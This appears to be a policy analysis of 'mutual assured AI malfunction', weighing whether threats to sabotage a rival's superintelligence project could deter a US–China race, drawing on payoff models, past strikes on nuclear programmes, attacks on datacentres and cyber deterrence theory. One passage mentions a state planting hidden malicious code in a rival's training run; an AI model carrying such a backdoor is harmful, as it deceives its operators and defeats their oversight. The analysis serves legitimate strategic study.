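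Suppose the United States and China are dividing benefits worth 10 a year for ten years. They are equally strong, the winner of a war would take everything, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. Fighting now is worth 40 to each of them (a half chance of 100, minus 10). An even split is worth 50, so both prefer it.

Now suppose that superintelligence will cut China's chance of winning a war to 10% from next year. Fighting then for the remaining 90 would bring China 9 on average and cost it 10, so China would have to accept even an offer of nothing from the United States. By staying at peace, China can therefore get at most this year's 10. It does better by fighting now, even though a lasting even split would have been better for both countries.

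An American promise to keep sharing would not solve this, because the United States would have to honour it even when it no longer needed to. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think AI makes such promises especially hard to believe. A penalty for breaking one may look large today but be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Power may also change a president who sincerely intends to show restraint, and later presidents may not share that intention.

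The example depends on war doing fairly little harm. If war reduced each side's payoff by 45, fighting now would be worth only 5 to China, and it would do better to take this year's 10 even if it expected nothing afterwards. Nuclear weapons make war at least that harmful. Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a nuclear state could still resist coercion over its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. If he is right, nuclear weapons also limit what China would lose by waiting.

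China may also be unsure that the American project threatens its survival. Patell and Guest point out that a rival might doubt that AI can bring total dominance, that the United States is about to achieve it, or that Americans would use it to threaten other countries' survival. If China gave the first claim a 50% chance of being true, and each later claim a 50% chance if the ones before it were true, it would see about a 13% chance that all three were true. Suppose that outcome is as bad for China as war, with a payoff of 0, and any other is a setback with a payoff of 45. With the earlier sabotage payoffs, China should then accept no more than a 21% risk of war to stop the American project.

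### How detection changes the result

In the example, power shifts whatever anyone does. In reality a state chooses whether to build a weapon or a superintelligence, and the threat of an attack may persuade it not to. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro model this choice in "Known Unknowns" (2014). The outcome depends on how large the shift in power would be and how easily the rival can detect the attempt:

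- If the shift would do the rival less harm than a preventive war, the rival has no credible threat and the state goes ahead.
- If the shift would do more harm than a war and the rival is sure to detect the attempt, the threat is credible, the state holds back and there is peace.
- If the shift would do more harm than a war but the rival may miss the attempt, the state is tempted to try in secret. Its rival may then attack on suspicion alone, sometimes hitting a state that was not trying at all.

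"Known Unknowns: Power Shifts, Uncertainty, and War" finds that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not developing the weapons its attacker fears. Its leading example of such a mistaken attack is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

MAIM needs a large shift in power and reliable detection. The size of the shift is disputed, and the evidence on false alarms and unpublished models suggests that detection is not yet reliable. The best theoretical argument for the inspections that Hendrycks and his co-authors want is that a credible threat without good detection can cause the attacks it was meant to make unnecessary.

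Mistakes also weaken the threat, because a state gains less by holding back if its rival might attack anyway. In the case with wider punishment, a 38% chance of effective sabotage was enough to deter. If a restrained state faced a 10% chance of the same punishment by mistake, the required chance would rise to 44%. It would rise to 56% if the chance of a mistake were 30%, so harsh threats need better intelligence than mild ones.

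### When RAND expects an attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply preventive-war theory to AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables in the framework:

- what kind of shift in power leaders expect
- how well each method of prevention would work
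- how much each method would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including a future in which the stronger rival makes extreme demands

The danger of an attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. Such leaders might risk an attack if they thought it wouldn't start a general war. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to attack.

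Clark infers that teaching leaders how powerful AI could become may make war more likely. MAIM has the same difficulty, since its threats are believable only if governments fear superintelligence. A RAND paper summarised in Argentina as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about the size and timing of the danger could strengthen the pressure to act, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over it.

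Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A second version of the work, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

A state that already has AGI may be better at attacking and harder to hurt in return. Sabotaging a rival's AI program would then be less risky for it and more likely to succeed, just when the rival most wants to stop it. This is nearly the reverse of what MAIM's supporters usually imagine, which is a worried laggard sabotaging the leader, and it suggests that the threat of malfunction may be far from mutual.

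Threats of sabotage could succeed even if the probability of war is low, since a threat that works perfectly never has to be carried out. A low probability of war is also compatible with frequent hacking that both sides keep below the level of war. Experts still disagree widely about how likely a preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest place *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high extreme and work led by Burdette at the low one.

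### What an attack would have to destroy

Hendrycks and colleagues base MAIM partly on "the relative ease of sabotaging" a dangerous AI project. But Mazarr, restating the RAND commentary's argument, says neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller adds that the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively.

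Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI depends on billions of dollars of hardware, in datacentres so large and hot that developers could not easily bury them. They also think the supply of advanced chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take a long time and hold back a developer that was trying to compete.

The two sides have different targets in mind. Crippling a whole industry might well mean hitting hundreds of sites, but delaying one company's attempt at a recursion might mean hitting only a few. The length of that delay would depend on how quickly the company could resume work elsewhere.

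Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers could move training to another site and rebuild what they lost. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI said it had turned an empty factory into a datacentre with 100,000 chips in 122 days. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. According to Kaplan of Anthropic, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A company that lost one datacentre could therefore repeat a training run of that size quite soon if it could borrow another datacentre. A recursion would be harder to move, because it would need enough computing power to run a huge number of AI researchers and their experiments.

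Destroying a datacentre does not destroy the model, because the developer can keep copies of the weights in several places. Developers also save their progress during training, so if an attack comes in the middle of a run, they may lose only the hardware and the work done since the last save.

Corrupting a model might do more lasting harm than destroying the data center it runs in. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden malicious code in an American training run, or just claim to have. The United States might then be afraid to use the model for military purposes, and backup copies would not help if they contained the same code. This would reduce the military threat from an American superintelligence, but probably not the danger of losing control of it.

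Chips are the best evidence for Hendrycks and Khoja's side of the argument. A company can put up a building in months, but most advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC. Blocking the supply would make destroyed datacentres very hard to replace, but it would not switch off chips already running, so a country with a large stockpile might keep its lead for some time. If China blocked Taiwan's exports by force, it would also start a much wider crisis than one over a single AI project.

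Mazarr also argues that a state could race to superintelligence before its rival struck, and then use it to prevent any attack. Suppose sabotage has a 95% chance of working if it comes in time, but there is a 20% chance that the racer finishes first. The overall chance of effective sabotage is then 76%, which is too low to deter in the case that required 86%.

This objection does not fit easily with Mazarr's own forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. If he is right, no state will suddenly become safe from attack. But a slow, uneven arrival would also give rivals less to fear, and so less reason to carry out the threat of sabotage.

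### Which threats are both believable and strong enough

A threat of milder sabotage is more credible, but the sabotage is less likely to stop a project. The table below compares three kinds of attack that Beijing might threaten on both counts. The probabilities are illustrative, and the probability of success assumes that war does not follow.

The last two columns depend on how much each state dreads war, measured as a ratio. For Washington, the ratio is how much worse war is than holding back, divided by how much better a successful race is than holding back. For Beijing, it is how much worse war is than tolerating the American project, divided by how much better successful sabotage is than tolerating it. A ratio of 2 means that war would be twice as bad as success would be good.

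| Attack | Chance of success | Risk of war | Beijing would carry it out if its ratio is | The threat would deter Washington if its ratio is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 20% | 1% | below 20 | above 76 |
| Open cyberattack | 50% | 10% | below 4.5 | above 3.75 |
| Missile strikes | 90% | 60% | below 0.6 | anything |

If both states dread war equally, covert sabotage is either credible or strong enough to deter, but never both. An open cyberattack is both credible and strong enough only if their ratios are between 3.75 and 4.5. A threat of missile strikes would deter anyone who believed it, but Beijing would launch them only if tolerating the American project were nearly as bad as war.

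Under the earlier payoffs, if an American superintelligence would be only a setback for China, the ratio is 9 and Beijing would go no further than covert sabotage. If it would be as bad as yielding in the chicken examples, the ratio is 1.5 and Beijing would carry out covert sabotage or a cyberattack but not missile strikes. If it would end China as a great power, the ratio is 0.25 and Beijing would rather launch missiles than tolerate the project, although it would do better to try a cyberattack first.

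The cyberattack in the table would stop an American project less than half the time, and it would deter mainly because it might lead to war. This is brinkmanship in Schelling's sense. It favours the side more willing to take risks, so the threat works best when Washington fears war more than Beijing does. Leaders may also not decide by rational calculation. Mueller recalls that Japan went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

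Washington could try to deter the sabotage by threatening to retaliate, and Wildeford and Delaney think this fear might stop China from attacking at all. But Mueller warns that retaliating in kind, by damaging China's AI industry, may not be enough. A state that is losing the race might willingly accept damage to its own AI industry in exchange for setting back its rival's more valuable one. To deter it, Washington would have to threaten something worse than equal damage, and China might doubt that Washington would go that far over a few damaged machines.

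Defences are similarly limited. They usually discourage an attacker by making failure likely, but Mueller notes that this works only if trying has serious drawbacks for the attacker. With a ratio of 1.5 and a 1% risk of war, Beijing would gain by attempting covert sabotage even with a 2% chance of success. Attacks that are easy to hide tend to do limited damage, and a state cannot prove that it has an effective cyberweapon without helping its rival defend against it. Washington could therefore face repeated sabotage attempts and still have no good reason to stop racing.

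## What past sabotage and strikes on weapons programmes achieved

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest historical precedent for the sabotage that mutual assured AI malfunction threatens, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare such sabotage to American action against Iran. From about 2009, Iran's enemies repeatedly sabotaged its nuclear programme over several years. They broke machinery with a computer worm, killed several scientists and caused explosions at the main plant, but Iran did not abandon the programme.

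Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Some were part of a larger war, as when the Allies attacked a Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's nuclear research in 1943. The four attacks below are closer to what MAIM's supporters have in mind, because stopping the programme was a main aim.

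| Target and means | Aim | Delay | Response | Did war follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981: Israeli air strike | Destroy a reactor before it started up | Disputed | A secret weapons programme | No |
| Syria, 2007: Israeli air strike | Destroy an unfinished reactor | Apparently permanent | Denied that it was a reactor | No |
| Iran, about 2009–10: computer worm | Break uranium centrifuges | Somewhere between almost none and two years | Replaced the centrifuges | No |
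| Iran, June 2025: Israeli and American air strikes | Destroy uranium plants | At least 16 months at the damaged sites | Fired missiles and kept inspectors out | Yes, for 12 days, and again from February 2026 |

### Why the United States did not attack China

The case most like a contest between great powers is China's nuclear programme, which the United States did not attack. In the early 1960s President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear facilities or sending paramilitary teams against them, and American officials discussed preventive action with Taiwan, according to the National Security Archive (2001). In July 1963 Kennedy also had his negotiator in Moscow sound out Khrushchev about stopping the programme. Khrushchev showed no interest, and historians disagree about whether Kennedy had force in mind.

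The State Department was less alarmed. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) describes a study which argued that China would remain so much weaker than the United States that a few bombs, or even long-range missiles, would not change much. The study predicted the same border wars and revolutionary wars as before and concluded that "present policies require no change". The official who wrote it estimated in a later paper that bombing would put the known plants out of action for a few years at best. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

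An American attack might also have hit the wrong target. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes a huge intelligence effort against the Chinese programme, but analysts still expected the first bomb to use plutonium. It used uranium from a plant they thought was not yet running, so an attack on China's reactors alone would not have prevented the test.

American officials had in effect judged the Chinese bomb to be only a setback. Under the sabotage payoffs used earlier, a state that sees a rival's project that way should accept no more than a 10% risk of war to stop it. Their judgement proved fairly accurate, since an American president visited Beijing within eight years. By the same reasoning, a government that expected a rival's superintelligence to be decisive might accept a higher risk of war to stop it.

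In 1969, during border fighting between the Soviet Union and China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear installations. China had already tested a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union did not attack, but it had several reasons for caution besides China's few nuclear weapons, including the size of the Chinese army and evident American disapproval.

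### Osirak and the programme that followed

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Israel wanted to act before the reactor started up, because bombing it later could have released radiation. The raid succeeded by that standard, as the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* observes. The UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned it, but Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not go to war with Israel.

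Israel may have overestimated the importance of the Osiraq reactor. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts that the raid substantially delayed an Iraqi bomb, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. French technicians and international inspectors would also have been able to notice an attempt to make it.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* draws on Iraqi sources that earlier writers did not have and finds that the attack on Osirak had mixed effects. It forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but it also triggered a secret weapons programme. That programme was grossly inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. A policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, warns that an attack can push a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.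 When American bombing began in 1991, planners knew about only a small part of Iraq's nuclear work. Inspectors found much of the rest after the war, and Iraq's defeat and the inspections ended the programme.

Defenders of Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor can fairly reply that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, possibly because the raid had pushed it onto a slower route to one. Nobody knows whether Saddam Hussein would have started a weapons programme without the raid. If he would have, the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by valuable time; otherwise, it helped cause the programme.

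Israel's 2007 bombing of a Syrian reactor is a better example for supporters of sabotage. Israel did not publicly admit the attack for more than ten years, and Syria denied that the building was a reactor. This suited both governments, because President Assad could avoid retaliating without seeming to back down. Syria is not known to have tried to replace the reactor before civil war broke out in 2011.

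### Stuxnet and the limits of quiet sabotage

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in June 2010, is the best-known case of cyber sabotage against a weapons programme. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. The worm attacked the control systems of centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas very fast, which raises the share that can sustain a chain reaction. Stuxnet changed the centrifuges' speed to make them fail while showing the operators normal readings.

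The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the Stuxnet worm may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Some of those may have failed anyway, because their design was unreliable. Iran replaced the broken machines within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

Estimates of the delay vary widely. Obama administration officials reportedly estimated that their cyber operations together set Iran back by 18 months to two years. In a 2013 article, the researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued that any setback was small and that Iran's enrichment performance improved during the period. Much of the disagreement is about how fast Iran would have expanded enrichment without the attack, which nobody can observe.

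A loss on the same scale would delay an AI developer only slightly. If it lost one-ninth of its chips at the start of a 90-day training run, the run would take about 101 days. Stuxnet's secrecy may have had a greater effect than the damage, because Iranian engineers spent months looking for faults in their own equipment. An AI developer might similarly lose much more time trying to work out why its training runs kept failing than it lost from the damage itself.

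Iran's enemies also attacked its nuclear scientists. A dataset described by Georgia Tech records at least four countries capturing, threatening, injuring or killing nuclear scientists in nine national programmes. The escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* does not include attacks on researchers, but a government that thought a few hundred people were essential to a rival's project might consider such attacks.

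Sabotage could also provoke Iran into enriching uranium to higher levels. In April 2021, two days after an attack cut the power at Natanz, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60% purity for the first time. Bombs generally use uranium enriched to about 90%. President Hassan Rouhani called the decision an answer to his enemies' malice, though Iran may have been looking for an excuse. The resulting stockpile became one of the main worries in 2025.

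Diplomacy removed far more centrifuges than Stuxnet did. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran cut the number installed from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and accepted close inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then gradually exceeded the limits. Sabotage and the threat of bombing may have helped bring Iran to the negotiations, although sanctions probably mattered more.

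### The 2025 strikes on Iran and what came after

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with attacks on three nuclear sites, using its largest bunker-busting bombs. Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the fighting. It also fired at an American air base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire began the next day.

Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had delayed it by only a few months, while the Pentagon soon estimated up to two years. The early assessment seems to have been too pessimistic about the plants themselves. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Security Council that his agency had seen no activity to repair or rebuild any damaged facility since June 2025, according to the Free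 Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026).

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to have been operating, but nobody outside Iran can account for the country's highly enriched uranium, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). The IAEA puts that stockpile at 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%. About 42 kilograms is enough for one bomb if enriched further, which is consistent with the estimate of up to ten bombs in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

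Outsiders also know less than they did before the attack. Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report from November in which the agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

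A second, much longer war began on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first ended. Trump said a major reason for it was to deny Iran a nuclear weapon, though he still maintained that the 2025 strikes had obliterated the programme. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026) notes that nuclear facilities came under attack again. The absence of rebuilding therefore does not show how long the 2025 damage would have lasted by itself. Iran may have seen little point in repairing buildings that its enemies could bomb again.

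This loss of access may be the most awkward part of the record for MAIM, which depends on inspections. A state that has just been attacked has good reason to hide whatever survived, and Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites. An AI developer would find hiding easier, since it can copy a model's weights in hours, while moving uranium requires vehicles and containers that satellites might spot.

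### When drones hit datacentres

Iran carried out the first known deliberate military attacks on commercial datacentres during the 2026 war. Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) datacentres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS confirmed the damage within two days. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and that water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

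More attacks followed. In April the Financial Times reported new damage in Bahrain, according to *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026). In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure there in retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power station, but AWS did not confirm this, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). Iranian computing facilities were also hit, with the Jerusalem Post reporting in March a strike on the Tehran datacentre of Bank Sepah, which pays much of Iran's armed forces.

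More than six months after the first attack, AWS said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates, and was still working on two others. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) adds that most customers had resumed operations elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. Some data that existed only at the damaged sites is permanently lost.

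This evidence supports both sides of the argument about sabotage. Cheap drones disabled large datacentres for at least six months, far longer than the 122 days xAI said it needed to fit out a new one, although continuing attacks would slow any repair. But most of the datacentres' work moved elsewhere. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon's cloud business still had record revenue in the second quarter, and that Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, largely on new infrastructure.

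RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* (2026), a commentary from a British defence think tank, suggests that Iran struck the data centres to harm America's Gulf allies, disrupt daily life and perhaps learn what military work the sites supported. Iran was not trying to stop AI development, and it probably did not know whether the American or Israeli armed forces used the sites at all. Cloud companies do not publish where each customer's work runs, and they can move it between sites. A state trying to sabotage one AI project would therefore struggle to find out which sites the project used unless it had good spies.

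The UAE responded by changing its plans for one of the largest AI projects outside the United States. In April Iran's armed forces had released a video that named the project's first phase, Stargate UAE, as a possible target and showed it on a map. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that officials now expect to spread most of the project across the country instead of on a single campus. They are also considering underground sites, blast-resistant concrete and air defences. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was going ahead as planned.

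This is the opposite of leaving datacentres exposed, as Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend. Iran, too, had built one of its enrichment plants inside a mountain, and America needed its heaviest conventional bombs to damage it. Governments that expect attacks seem to disperse and bury what they value, and an agreement to leave datacentres exposed would have to overcome that strong habit.

### How far the comparison goes

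In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to attack if they thought the other state might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. They also found that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers, who were willing to suffer substantial harm to stop a serious threat. Horschig's later *Turning a Blind Eye* covers a smaller set of preventive attacks up to 2023 and finds that such attacks have become more common overall.

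These findings support MAIM's claim that frightened governments will act, but they come almost entirely from attacks on weaker states without nuclear weapons. When Israel bombed Iraq's reactor, it could be confident that Iraq would not destroy Tel Aviv in response. One exception came in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles towards the Dimona nuclear site in Israel, which almost certainly had nuclear weapons by then. The missiles missed, and Israel, under American pressure, did not retaliate for them or for the missiles Iraq had been firing at its cities for weeks. No state has tried to cripple a nuclear-armed great power's most important technology in peacetime.

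A strike on an American or Chinese AI industry would therefore carry a risk that earlier attackers did not face. It would also have to hit more targets, because an AI industry has many datacentres and can shift work among them, whereas Iraq had one reactor worth bombing in 1981 and Iran had three working enrichment plants in 2025. Past attackers were also able to pick targets they thought they could destroy, so their success rate probably overstates the chance of success against a harder one.

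A dataset of attacks also leaves out programmes that governments never started because they feared attack. This gap matters because MAIM is supposed to work by preventing projects, not by wrecking them. Programmes deterred this way are hard to identify. Taiwan and South Korea gave up nuclear weapons programmes in the 1970s and 1980s without being bombed, but they did so largely because they depended on American protection. Neither Washington nor Beijing has that kind of leverage over the other.

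An attack could also change who runs the project. Iraq's nuclear programme became more secret and more military after Osirak. If China damaged an American company's datacentre, Congress might well respond by funding the government-run Manhattan Project for AI that *Superintelligence Strategy* argues against.

Defenders of MAIM can answer that sabotage would not need to delay an AI programme for as long as a nuclear one. Delaying Iraq by a year did little good if Iraq was willing to keep trying for ten, but in AI a few months could decide who leads. At the tenfold research speed used earlier, a six-month delay would cut a seven-month American lead to one month, reducing it from almost six years' worth of research to ten months' worth.

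That advantage would last only if the United States did not sabotage China's project in return. If it did, and also caused a six-month delay, the lead would return to seven months. Repeated attacks might also have diminishing returns, because the victim learns from each one. If the first attack caused a six-month delay and each later attack caused half as much as the one before, the total delay would never reach a year. That delay could still be very valuable to someone who thought both countries needed more time to make AI safe or to negotiate, but each new attack would again risk war.

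## What cyber deterrence and cyber persistence theory predict

Stuxnet worked largely because Iran did not know about it, but a threat deters only if the rival knows about it. Hacking is the most likely way to sabotage an AI project without starting a war, so MAIM needs cyber threats that are both known and effective. Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethink Cyber Deterrence*, report that scholars and officials still disagree about how well deterrence works in cyberspace. According to cyber persistence theory, deterrence mostly does not work there, and states compete through constant low-level operations instead. If that is right, states in an AI race will continually steal from and interfere with each other's projects rather than settle into a standoff.

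### Why cyber threats are hard to make

A state can punish a hacker only if it knows who the hacker is. When thieves stole 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia, but the US Justice Department later identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American (Joseph Nye, *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, 2017). Governments also use criminals and activists as proxies. Chatham House (2026) notes that international law makes it hard to hold a state responsible for its proxies, because the victim has to show how far the state controlled them.

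Nye thinks attribution is difficult but often good enough. A government deciding whether to retaliate does not need proof that would convince a court, and it can combine evidence from networks with reports from spies. The attacker cannot be sure how much the victim has worked out.

Attackers also cannot be sure what their attacks will do. The target may have fixed the flaw an attack relies on, or may run its network in a way the attacker does not understand. The victim may be just as unsure what an attack means. Nye cites Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan's example of a small power cut, which could be a warning, a failed attempt at something much bigger or an accident during spying. A failed training run would be at least as hard to interpret, because training runs also fail for ordinary reasons.

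Threats of cyberattack are less believable when the effects are uncertain (Lonergan and Montgomery 2022, *What is the Future of Cyber Deterrence?*, citing earlier work by Erica Borghard, now Lonergan, and Shawn Lonergan). Cyberattacks usually do less damage than other weapons, so a rival may doubt that a state would bother to carry out its threat.

Secrecy is the hardest problem for cyber deterrence. A state can parade its nuclear missiles because seeing them does not help anyone stop them. A cyberattack usually depends on a flaw or deception that the target has not noticed, so describing the attack would help the target block it. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) conclude in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that states do better to use cyber capabilities than to threaten with them, and that the opposite is true of nuclear weapons. An AI developer that did not know its project was compromised would have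 no reason to slow down.

An article from Harvard's Belfer Center suggests that a state can partly solve this problem by deliberately revealing one method, so that its rival infers it has others. Suppose Beijing has five independent ways to disable an American project, each with a 40% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 92%. If Beijing reveals one and Washington blocks it, the other four still give an 87% chance, just above the 86% needed to deter a racer in one of the earlier examples. If Beijing had only two methods, revealing one would cut its chance from 64% to 40%. The tactic therefore suits a state with many methods. But Washington cannot count methods it has not seen, and it may find other flaws while fixing the first.

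### What else restrains hackers

Nye argues that nuclear deterrence is a misleading standard for cyber deterrence because it aims to prevent every attack. He compares deterring hackers to deterring crime, where partial success is still useful. He describes four restraints, two of which work even if nobody can identify the attacker.

| Restraint | How it works | Must the victim know who attacked? |
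|---|---|---|
| Punishment | The victim may retaliate, by hacking or by other means | Usually |
| Denial | Good defences and backups make an attack look futile | No |
| Entanglement | The attack would also harm the attacker | No |
| Norms | The attack would damage the attacker's reputation | To some extent |

One form of punishment works even on anonymous attackers. If the victim publishes the attacker's code, everyone can repair the flaw it uses, and the attacker loses a tool that may have been expensive.

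Nye's example of entanglement is a Chinese attack on the American power grid, which would hurt China too because the two economies depend on each other. North Korea, which trades little, would have less to lose. On norms, a United Nations expert group focused in 2015 on protecting certain civilian targets in peacetime, because a ban on cyberweapons would be almost impossible to verify.

In an AI race, most of these restraints would hold back the saboteur rather than the racer. Entanglement might discourage Beijing from wrecking American datacentres, but it would not discourage an American company from building superintelligence inside them. Under MAIM, states would also give up some of their denial by leaving AI projects exposed to a rival superpower.

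Punishment has had at least one partial success. The United States indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial hacking in 2014 and signalled in the summer of 2015 that it might impose sanctions. That September, Xi Jinping agreed with President Obama that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for economic advantage. Nye says this dramatically changed China's stated policy, and perhaps its behaviour. The pressure came from the indictments and possible sanctions, not from threats of hacking. The agreement did not settle the matter permanently, given the White House's 2026 accusations about distillation, although distillation need not involve hacking.

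### Cyber persistence theory and its forecast for AI

In *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that deterrence is the wrong starting point for cyberspace. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody uses the weapons, but computer networks keep rivals in constant contact, and someone is always finding a new flaw. A state that holds back and relies on its threats gives its rivals time to exploit those flaws.

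Cyber persistence theory distinguishes coercion, which works only if the victim decides to give way (for example, by shutting down a project), from exploitation, which does not need the victim's cooperation. A state that copies a rival's model weights has them whatever the rival decides. Each gain may be too small to fight over, but enough of them could shift the balance of power.

States still keep within limits. According to Lonergan and Montgomery, Fischerkeller attributes this to tacit bargaining, in which rivals repeatedly test one another, learn what each will tolerate, and arrive at an "agreed competition" without signing anything.

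US Cyber Command adopted a similar approach in 2018, when it called for "persistent action" against rivals' hackers. Lonergan and Montgomery think constant operations alone can't deal with every kind of threat and that deterrence is possible under some conditions. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* describes less conflict between constant operations and deterrence, because disrupting hackers also helps deter them by making their work harder and more expensive.

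The earlier payoffs can show what the theory implies for an AI race. Suppose Beijing has secret access to an American laboratory. Each month of theft is worth 3, and the laboratory has a 10% chance each month of finding the intruders and shutting them out. The expected value of the access is therefore 30 (3 divided by 0.1). Sabotage would reveal the intrusion and end the theft.

| How Beijing sees the American project | Gain from successful sabotage | Better use of the access |
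|---|---|---|
| A setback | 5 | Theft |
| As bad as yielding in the chicken examples | 20 | Theft |
| The end of China as a great power | 40 | Sabotage |

This assumes that sabotage is certain to work and carries no risk of war. Even with those assumptions in favor of sabotage, Beijing would prefer to steal unless it feared a disastrous outcome. It might also interfere in small ways that looked like ordinary faults, because it could do so without losing its access.

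The forecast is therefore steady theft and quiet interference, with no point at which both sides stop and only monitor each other. Beijing could plan to steal first and sabotage later if the project became more threatening, but it would have only a 28% chance of keeping its access for a year.

The theory assumes that competition never ends, which may not hold for superintelligence. A state that loses some secrets this year can usually steal others next year. But if one project could bring lasting dominance, its rivals might not get another chance to catch up, and they would have much less reason to respect tacit limits.

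### What cyber operations have achieved

Ryan Maness, Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and others have built a dataset of publicly known cyber operations between rival states. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes a version with 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. Espionage made up 61% of them, and simple disruption, such as knocking a website offline, made up 28%. Only 10.7% were "degradation", which means serious damage to a network or its functions. No incident scored above six on a severity scale where ten is an attack that causes massive loss of life.

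Very few of these operations persuaded the victim to concede anything. The table compares four counts by overlapping research teams, including one from the 2018 book *Cyber Strategy* and one from a Cato Institute paper. Three of the concession figures are calculated from the published percentages.

| Source | Operations | Concessions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cyber Strategy* | 192 | 11 | 5.7% |
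| Cato Institute paper | 272 | 11 | 4.0% |
| Dataset, version 1.5 | 266 | 12 | 4.5% |
| Dataset, version 2.0 | 433 | 12 | 2.8% |

The success rate has fallen because the researchers found many more operations but hardly any more concessions. Most operations were probably not meant to win concessions. But even if all 12 concessions in the latest version came from operations other than espionage, the success rate for those operations would be only 7%. In Sechser and Fuhrmann's data on military threats, the success rate was 20% for nuclear states and 32% for others. All 11 successes in the Cato paper also involved other pressure, such as sanctions, diplomacy or military threats.

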